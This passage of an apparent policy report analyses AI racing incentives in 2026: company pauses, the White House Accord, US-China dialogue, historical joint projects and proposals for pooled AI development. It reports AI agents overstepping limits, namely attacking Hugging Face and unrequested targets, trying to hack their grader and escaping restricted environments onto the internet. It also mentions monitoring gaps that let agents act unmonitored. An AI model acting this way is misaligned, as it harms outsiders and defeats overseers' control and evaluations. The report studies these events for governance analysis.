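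This closely matches the racing account, and only the leader may wait in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* too. The condition makes sense for a single company, but if every company adopted it and the top two or three were level, none of them would ever pause. Anthropic's rewrite is also better evidence than a speech about competition would be, because the company had built its reputation on caution and weakening a well-known promise had a downside for it.

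Officials in Washington applied similar reasoning to the whole country. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. China may not be the only reason for this position, since Trump dislikes international rules on AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

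### Companies that stopped on their own

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work. OpenAI paused some work in August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026) and paused more widely in September (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It also decided not to release one model (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic paused some of its work too (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026) and had a delay in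 the autumn (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, reprinted from Axios).

| What the company did | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models (August) | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, but until August 28 for its largest planned training run |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests (August) | Break-ins by its models during its own tests | Several weeks |
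| OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models (September) | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits | Open-ended when reported |
| Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of building a model (autumn) | Concern about its strongest models, with no single incident named | Six weeks |

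During the 11 days in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network security and resumed training on October 1.

These pauses fit a version of the racing account in which a developer responds to the part of the danger that it bears itself, but contradict a simpler version in which no company ever stops alone. A company whose agents attack outsiders can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, opened an investigation into several AI companies.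 Four of the five steps in the table followed a failure that the company had found in its own systems, and a racing developer would stop for that too.

Outsiders don't know how far the pauses set developers back, but Gan's assumptions allow a rough estimate. An 11-day delay would lower a developer's odds against each rival by about 3%, and a six-week delay would lower them by about 10%. These figures may be too high, because other work continued and a halt in training doesn't necessarily delay the next model by the same amount. A company that was racing hard could still easily accept a 3% reduction in its odds to prevent another break-in. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more in sales, but the company could still use the model for its own research.

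Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain as self-protection, because it came before the new model existed and could do harm. But Anthropic was also better placed than others to delay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a share sale in preparation. Anthropic's February policy allows the company to wait when it is in the lead.

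The formal models also leave out a company's staff. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed by November that their companies' most powerful internal AI models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. A company that ignored them could lose researchers to a more careful rival. Competition for staff might therefore slow development a little, although competition for customers speeds it up.

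There is no public sign that any company paused because a rival had. The August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came close together, but each company was dealing with its own incidents.

### Calls for a common pace

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a non-binding statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research themselves. The signatories were in a position to know about the pressure, so this is good evidence that it exists, though not of how strong it is. Companies also have a reason to blame competition, since it spares them from defending their own choices.

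In his September 12 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

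Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on development speed, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators, which required it to give up some secrecy but not to slow down. Amodei reasoned as a developer in Gan's model would, leaving the limits on speed to coordination, which he said would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

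Rivals responded the same day. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, also expressed support. But Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give users more time to decide whether to replace people with AI, but it would also hide more of each company's progress from its rivals, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

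The commitment to evaluators had some effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with them by November. At OpenAI, a pilot review by two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

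The apparent agreement on speed led to a lawsuit within a week. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Their case relies on public statements, and *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) highlights two of them. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. A court will have to decide whether such statements amount to an agreement. None of the reported replies to Amodei set a speed or a date.

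American antitrust law makes it much easier for companies to agree on safety practice than on speed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that officials from the FTC and the Justice Department have said safety work needs no special exemption. A joint policy statement from 2014 reassures companies that they can share technical information about cyber threats if they avoid subjects such as prices, output and strategic plans. It doesn't necessarily protect an agreement about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect large companies from new competitors. The companies might therefore have no agreement on speed because they fear losing in court, as well as because they compete.

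On November 30, the leading companies asked for limits again, this time in more detail. Amodei proposed legislation that would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. In a hypothetical case where a company would otherwise build six models in succession over 18 months, the waits could add 12 to 18 months, at least as long as the delay in Gan's limited common rule. They would add much less if the company could do most of the development work with its older models in the meantime.

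Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a limit on capability instead. Companies would agree on how intelligent an AI system may become relative to people, and would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. They warned that even perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A week earlier, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. These statements come closer to describing gradual disempowerment than the earlier ones about rogue agents, but a limit on capability wouldn't stop firms from replacing people with the AI they already have.

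David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could absorb the cost of the rules and small ones couldn't. Another explanation, from the racing models, is that each company wants a limit but would fall behind if it adopted one alone. Leading companies would ask for regulation under either explanation, so such requests aren't evidence for one over the other. A company's support for a rule that let its rivals catch up would be more informative. Amodei doesn't support letting China catch up, since he wants to keep the American controls on chip exports. He also rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks careful developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

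Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a written agreement on safety practice, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and both an internal team and an outside auditor are to check those controls. A committee of independent board members is to review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems.

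The accord is meant to prevent a repeat of the summer's failures, in part through controls to stop models from hacking or entering systems without permission. But it sets no limit on speed and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and notes doubts about how strict and clear the controls are.

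At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they promised only that they "will aim to" convene the board committees by the same date. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether the companies meet these deadlines.

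The quality of the audits will be harder to judge. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her own firm sells AI assessments, so stricter requirements might bring it business, but the question is fair when companies hire their own auditors.

Six competitors accepted the same obligations, which shows that rivals can reciprocate when the obligations demand little and put no one at a disadvantage. It doesn't show whether they would also accept a shared delay. The administration could still propose one. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, whose report on risks and opportunities is due around February 1, 2027. But the force's stated purpose includes ensuring that the United States continues to lead the world in AI.

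### Washington and Beijing

China's first response to Amodei was hostile. Alberto quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times, which described his proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. But the two governments had already held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

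In a speech in November, Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could quickly warn the other about a serious AI incident. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. It is less clear whether officials held the separate session the White House had promised by November.

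Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He hasn't explained how this fits with his opposition to "globalist regulation".

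None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. Neither the promise nor a warning channel requires either side to give up anything it wants, and the same is true of the two governments' earlier limit on the role of AI. While the US was cooperating with China on accidents, it was also trying to slow China down. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

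The talks could also be short-lived. China's commerce ministry treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade negotiations, and the US-China trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Both governments have sought partners for rival groupings. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, to work on international rules and help developing countries gain access to AI. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with allies including Japan and South Korea, mainly to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other AI inputs. Neither government founded its grouping to build frontier AI jointly. Even close cooperation within either grouping does nothing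 to slow the race between the two leading powers, and it could make both stronger competitors.

### No pooled development so far

No frontier developers are publicly known to have pooled their development. The closest case is a safety partnership between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which had been active for several weeks by mid-September. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report of the partnership. Sharing safety findings can make AI less dangerous however fast it is developed, but the three companies still build separate models and compete for the same customers. To end the contest in Gan's model, they would also have to share their capability research.

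The events of 2026 therefore don't test the pooling claim directly. They provide little evidence that pooling would fail, because the companies mainly proposed audits, evaluators and shared limits, which would leave them separate. Racing incentives may explain why nobody proposed a merger, since a company that expects to win has little reason to exchange its lead for a fixed share. But the founders may also prefer to run their own companies, and a merger between market leaders would face antitrust objections at least as serious as those against a shared speed limit.

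## What earlier joint technology projects achieved

No frontier AI developers have pooled their work, so the nearest evidence comes from older technologies. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and the Soviet Union refused. European states have run the physics laboratory CERN together since 1954. Intelsat, which began in 1964, built the first global system of communications satellites under American leadership. The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all of human DNA, competed with a private company. Real projects rarely met the conditions that made pooling work in the two-developer example: fixed shares, no private programmes and no serious outside rival.

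### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A government committee asked a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how to prevent an arms race. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the experts proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still build power stations, using material the Authority supplied.

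The experts wanted ownership because they didn't think inspection would be enough. If countries may run their own uranium plants, inspectors have to work out what each plant is really for. They wouldn't have to do this if only the Authority could run them, because any other plant would be a violation. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a revised plan to the UN that June, called such a plant "an unambiguous danger signal" in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Pooling can therefore make cheating less tempting and easier to detect, but it would help less with detection for AI because secret training runs are harder to spot.

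The Authority's plants would have been spread around the world, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. Baruch thought a country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized one of these plants. A joint project that collapsed could leave its members closer to a dangerous technology than if the project had never existed.

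Baruch also insisted that no country could use its UN veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this dispute less important than it looked because, with or without a veto, the only real penalty for a great power would have been the threat of war.

The order of steps was a harder problem. Baruch wanted a survey of uranium supplies near the start, but the Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working. If the deal had collapsed after the survey, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned where the Soviet uranium was. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that his government was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before it decided whether to keep playing. The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite bias. It required countries to destroy all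 atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and left each country to punish its own violators. The Soviets argued that talks couldn't be fair while the Americans could use their monopoly as a threat, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American proposals in December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the proposals from being adopted.

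Neither side slowed its programme during the talks. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection in November 1946, but Holloway doesn't take this as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe find that American officials had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes. Governments can discuss restraint for months without intending to practise it, which is a reason not to read too much into the American-Chinese talks of 2026.

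Many American officials expected their nuclear lead to last. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the industry to come close to matching that project. The Soviets tested a bomb the following year. The combined American and Soviet stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes would each probably have been enough. The central difficulty was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed to the Soviet Union a threat to its survival, and better diplomacy would not have solved this. Zaidi and Dafoe do think a bargain would have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong, which fits the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues. But the plan is a single case, and they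 warn against drawing conclusions mainly from how it ended.

### CERN

CERN's founders had much less to compete over. After the Second World War, physicists including Niels Bohr lobbied European governments for a joint laboratory, because particle physics needed machines that no European country could afford alone. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public.

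According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council, which decides by simple majority. Germany can accept the same vote as a country that pays far less because choosing the wrong accelerator would not make Germany noticeably poorer or less safe. A large country would be much less likely to accept equal votes in a laboratory that could determine its military strength.

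CERN largely ended the competition among European countries to build the biggest accelerators, but not the competition with the United States. CERN discovered the W and Z particles in 1983, the American laboratory Fermilab found the top quark in 1995, and both searched for the Higgs boson before CERN found it in 2012. This rivalry eased mainly because the machines became more expensive. Congress cancelled a giant American collider in 1993, and the United States later helped pay for CERN's collider.

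CERN also keeps some competition inside the project. Two separate teams, ATLAS and CMS, look for the same particles with different detectors and check each other's results. A joint AI project could use a similar arrangement to reduce the danger of a shared fault, though the teams might start to race each other.

CERN produced one invention of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, and gave it away in 1993. The companies that made the most money from it had no connection to CERN, and many were American. CERN's members could accept this because none of them had joined to make money. Governments and investors who had paid for a joint frontier model would be much less willing to accept such an outcome, so CERN offers little guidance on how to divide the gains.

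### Intelsat

Communications satellites were commercially valuable, and governments cared who controlled them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the American government wanted to beat the Soviet Union quickly in space and to gain influence in developing countries. The government also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three of its 15 directors appointed by the president, to set up a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States and 18 other countries had an agreement ready to sign.

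The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member a quota based on its expected use of the system. The quota set the member's share of the costs, its ownership of the satellites and its votes. Comsat held the American quota and managed the system.

| Founding member | Quota | Share of the first $200 million |
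|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | $122.0 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5% | $17.0 million |
| Twelve other European states together | 9.9% | $19.8 million |

The American vote was enough to decide ordinary matters, as long as members with another 8.5 points attended the meeting. For 14 kinds of important decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, the winning side needed 12.5 points more than the largest member held, which at the start meant 73.5 points. The other members had only 39, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. But the United States also needed some European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5 of the 12.5 extra points.

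If members did not agree on certain urgent decisions within 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra points to 8.5, the exact total those three countries held. A united Europe could therefore delay the choice of satellite but not block it. Forethought reports that, in practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The founders designed the arrangement so that American control would shrink. Newcomers could receive up to 17% of the votes, and every founder's share would fall in proportion, so the American share could drop from 61% to no lower than 50.6% (61 × 0.83). The founders also promised to negotiate a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and Comsat lost its role as manager by 1979.

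The United States accepted the eventual loss of its majority because it cared most about the early decisions. It used that majority to secure satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on Earth and can serve cheap ground stations in poor countries. AT&T preferred a different design, which would probably have linked America and Europe sooner. Votes mattered less once the system was built. A country developing AI might not make the same bargain if it expected its lead to grow, because it would be giving up its majority just as the decisions became more important.

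European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but realised that they lacked the technology, so they joined. Membership gave them a say in Intelsat, a return on their investment and free use of inventions from its contracts for the satellite system. It also gave their companies a chance at those contracts. The United States needed them too, because a satellite link is useless without a ground station at the other end.

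Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Its members weren't racing each other, since a country couldn't increase its quota by launching first. The Soviet Union stayed outside and set up a smaller system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and armed forces kept their own satellites. Pooling the work reduced competition among allies, but the Americans had done it partly to beat the Soviet Union.

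Regional satellite systems and undersea fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. Its members privatised it in 2001, by which time the Cold War reasons for the project had also disappeared.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year programme, funded mainly by the American government and later also by the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. Laboratories in six countries eventually divided the work. In 1996 the laboratories' leaders agreed in Bermuda to release new DNA sequences publicly, preferably within 24 hours. This policy is close to the complete sharing in Gan's model.

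In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years and sell access to the results. Celera could download everything the public project released while keeping its own data private, so it always had at least as much data as its rival. Immediate publication ends a race only if everyone does it, and one well-funded company was able to restart the race by keeping its data private.

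The rivalry almost certainly sped up the work. Within months the public project moved its target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and added an earlier deadline for a rough draft. Faster sequencing machines, which both sides bought from Celera's parent company, made this possible, so the project would probably have beaten its original schedule without the rivalry. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000.

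The haste reduced quality, and the public draft contained roughly 150,000 gaps. Scientists from the public project argued in 2002 that Celera's version depended too heavily on public data to count as an independent check, which Celera's scientists disputed. The public laboratories kept working after the announcement, and by April 2003 they had reduced the gaps to fewer than 400. They could repair a rushed draft because it harmed nobody while it was incomplete, but AI developers might not get a second attempt if a frontier system escaped their control.

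Celera's secrecy had a more lasting effect. Racing got the first results sooner, but private ownership of some results slowed the work that built on them. The economist Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied genes that Celera sequenced before the public project did. Celera's restrictions on these genes ended within about two years, when the public project published the same sequences, but she estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30%.

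### When competition fell

| | What members pooled | Who controlled it | Who stayed outside | Did competition fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Nothing; the plan covered uranium and dangerous plants | Would have been a UN authority | The Soviet Union, building its own bomb | No |
| CERN | Money and large machines | Member states, one vote each | American and Soviet laboratories | Yes within Europe, much less with the United States |
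| Intelsat | Capital, satellites and inventions | The United States at first, then shared | The Soviet Union; armed forces | Yes among members, for over a decade |
| Human Genome Project | Sequencing work and data | Public and charitable funders | Celera, from 1998 | No, it increased after Celera entered |

Intelsat reduced competition the most, and its members included both the leading country and those that might have become that country's commercial rivals. The potential rivals joined because they couldn't build a good system alone. The Soviet Union in 1946 believed it could build a bomb, and Celera believed it could sequence the genome, so neither needed a partner. In AI, many American allies are roughly where Europe was in the 1960s, while China already has frontier developers. The precedents therefore suggest that a pool of American allies is much more achievable than one that includes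 China, but the allied pool would do less to end the race.

American allies might bargain harder over AI than they did over satellites. Forethought points out that the United States depends on chips made in Taiwan and on the Dutch machines that make them, whereas in 1964 it did not depend on its allies' technology in this way. This leverage might win the allies better terms, but it could also slow the negotiations.

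### The limits of historical analogy

People looking for models tend to find the projects that survived, because failed ones are less often remembered. In the 1960s European governments tried to build a rocket together, with Britain, France and West Germany each responsible for one stage, but it never put a satellite into orbit. In 1973 Siemens, Philips and the French computer maker CII pooled their computer businesses as Unidata to compete with IBM. The partnership ended two years later, when France chose to merge CII with an American-linked company instead. Unidata may be a better guide to a merger of AI companies than CERN is, because its partners had profitable products and other possible allies.

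Selection also happens before a project starts, because governments tend to pool work when they have little to lose by sharing it, as with particle physics, or when most of them couldn't do it alone. The record of successful projects would look encouraging even if pooling nearly always failed for technologies that every participant badly wanted to control. A fair estimate of the success rate would need a list of all serious proposals, including those that never got past a first meeting. Advocates also choose which cases to study. Forethought, which wrote the favourable history of Intelsat, later proposed an "Intelsat for AGI" in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

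The main difficulty is that none of the four projects pooled a technology that was both commercially and militarily decisive and already held by private companies. Atomic bombs were decisive in war, but nuclear power had no proven commercial value in 1946, and governments owned the programmes. Satellites were commercially valuable and had military uses, but the American government controlled the rockets, so it could keep AT&T from launching its own system without taking over an existing business. The genome had commercial value but little military importance.

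Private companies now lead AI development and own most of the chips, so a government that wanted a joint project would have to buy out, compel or persuade them. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons eventually bring little advantage, because a country that can retaliate after any attack is already fairly safe. AI has no obvious point at which further advances bring little advantage. A country that was behind when it joined an AI project could therefore fear falling further behind for as long as the project lasted, and the order of steps would be even harder to settle than in 1946.

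None of these projects tried to limit how much people used the technology, either. According to an anniversary booklet from COMSAT, a call from New York to London cost $12 before Intelsat's first satellite and $5 or less by the late 1970s, and satellites came to carry about two-thirds of transoceanic communications. Better cables may explain part of the fall in price. But Intelsat's members set it up to spread satellite communications as widely as possible, and a joint AI project with the same aim would probably speed up the replacement of human work.

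## Designs for developing advanced AI jointly

When CERN and Intelsat began, no member had to give up a profitable product. A joint AI project would have to attract companies and states that already have frontier models or hope to build them, and then stop them from running rival programmes.

### How sharing is meant to end the race

Members of a joint project agree on how to divide the benefits of advanced AI, so none of them gains by developing it before its partners. They can see each other's work, so they need not fear that a partner is secretly ahead. They also set the pace together, so a member can ask for another six months of testing without falling behind. In Gan's model, separate companies lose their reason to race in much the same way if they publish every finding immediately.

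These designs fail if a member can gain by cheating. In the earlier example, developers A and B each expect 5 from a careful pool that splits the prize of 10. Suppose B also runs a fast secret programme, which has probability p of beating the pool and winning B the whole prize. The added danger lowers each developer's expected payoff by 3. If the programme loses and nobody finds out, B still collects 5 from the pool. B therefore expects 10p + 5(1 − p) − 3, which is more than 5 when p is above 60%. If A would discover the programme and cancel B's share, B expects 10p − 3 and gains by cheating only when p is above 80%.

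If the pool holds most of the world's compute, p is small, and good inspection raises the chance of success a member would need for cheating to be worthwhile. Neither measure helps if a rival outside the pool is equally fast, because the members would still be racing against it.

A and B must also be persuaded to join, and each will compare its share of the pool with what it expects from a race. Suppose the danger is milder, so that each fast developer lowers both payoffs by 1 instead of 3. If A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning a race, it expects 7 from racing (9 minus 2). If B thinks its own chance is 60%, it expects 4. Together they want at least 11, but a careful pool produces only 10. At this level of danger, they can agree only if their estimates of their own chances add up to 140% or less. At the original level, a race lowers each payoff by 6, and some split will satisfy both however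 confident they are. Fear of catastrophe therefore helps a pool to form, just as it helps separate rivals to hold back.

A must also be able to trust that it will receive its promised share. Once it has handed over its methods, it has less to bargain with, and a majority with the power to change the rules could also reduce that share.

### A "CERN for AI" that starts small

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes a civilian project that companies and countries would join gradually. They would first build secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety research and agree on a plan for scaling up. They would combine their compute and methods only after that, to build AI well beyond human ability, and would finally distribute weaker versions of it around the world. Brundage puts security first because thieves could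 otherwise steal everyone's best methods from one place.

Members could commit resources gradually, so that none has to take a large risk at any one moment. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. Members could also sign commitments that take effect only when enough others have signed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar path for a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and, if that went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects. A gradual start makes joining easier, but it delays the benefit, because a company that has pooled only 3% of its compute has nearly as much reason to race as before.

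The project might also speed up AI progress. Brundage expects this to happen once members combine their work, because no company has most of the compute today and the companies' secret methods only partly overlap. He thinks faster progress is acceptable if the safety work has gone well. If it hasn't, the project could slow down, but only while it still leads outsiders.

Brundage leaves most of the voting rules open, though he wants riskier decisions to need wider approval. He warns that a member with a secret programme could vote to slow the pool while its own work caught up, so he suggests that people chosen by lot might make some of the decisions. He would also divide secret methods among separate teams to limit what a defector could take. This conflicts with the idea that members should see each other's work, and he accepts that it may prove impractical.

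Brundage says the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan. He is unsure what to do about military AI, doesn't say how members would sell what they build, and doesn't think the project can ignore China for long. The obvious objection is that the Baruch Plan failed over the same kind of distrust. Brundage replies that private companies, not armies, developed AI, and that the chip supply chain has bottlenecks such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of a machine essential for advanced chips. These bottlenecks would help a pool stay ahead of outsiders, but they don't give China a reason to trust it, and Brundage thinks China may have its own competitive supply chain within several years.

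### An American majority with foreign checks

*An international project to develop AGI*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, is far more specific and comes with a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. Anyone in a member country would need permission for a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, the number of calculations used to train a model. Inspectors would check that such a model couldn't automate AI research to any meaningful extent.

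The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Other countries and large companies could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and which values to build into it, would need two-thirds of the vote and, according to Forethought's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

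The draft treaty leaves out the second requirement, that six of the nine founders must agree. This requirement matters more than it seems to, because without it the United States could make every major decision alone if only the founders' shares count at first. It would start with 52 votes out of 67, or 78%. If unsold shares also count towards the total, the United States would need another 14.7 points of support, and nearly all of the other eight founders would have to agree, since they have only 15 points between them.

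Forethought also proposes physical checks. Half of the project's compute would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model. Forethought concedes that the United States might not tolerate the kill switches. A milder version would let each country destroy only the chips it owned.

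The United States might accept such an arrangement because it would share the cost with its allies, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or build a rival project. Forethought argues that these threats needn't be very credible, because the allies would be asking for influence over only a few decisions. Forethought considers this limited influence the core of the plan, since it would also keep bureaucracy from slowing the project.

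Most of the allies, however, aren't racing the United States now. The most important race is with China. China could buy some of the 23% but could never outvote the founders. If it stayed outside and followed the rules, its share of the reserved 10% would be roughly 1% of the equity, since half of the 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population. It would also be able to buy access to some models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that expected to build AGI itself would probably find this a poor offer, and Salib's prediction that China will refuse to be permanently second applies here too.

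Forethought calls its own proposal "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and doesn't currently plan to develop it further. The proposal's author has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. He also lists bad decisions, bureaucracy and concentrated power as risks.

### One laboratory with exclusive rights

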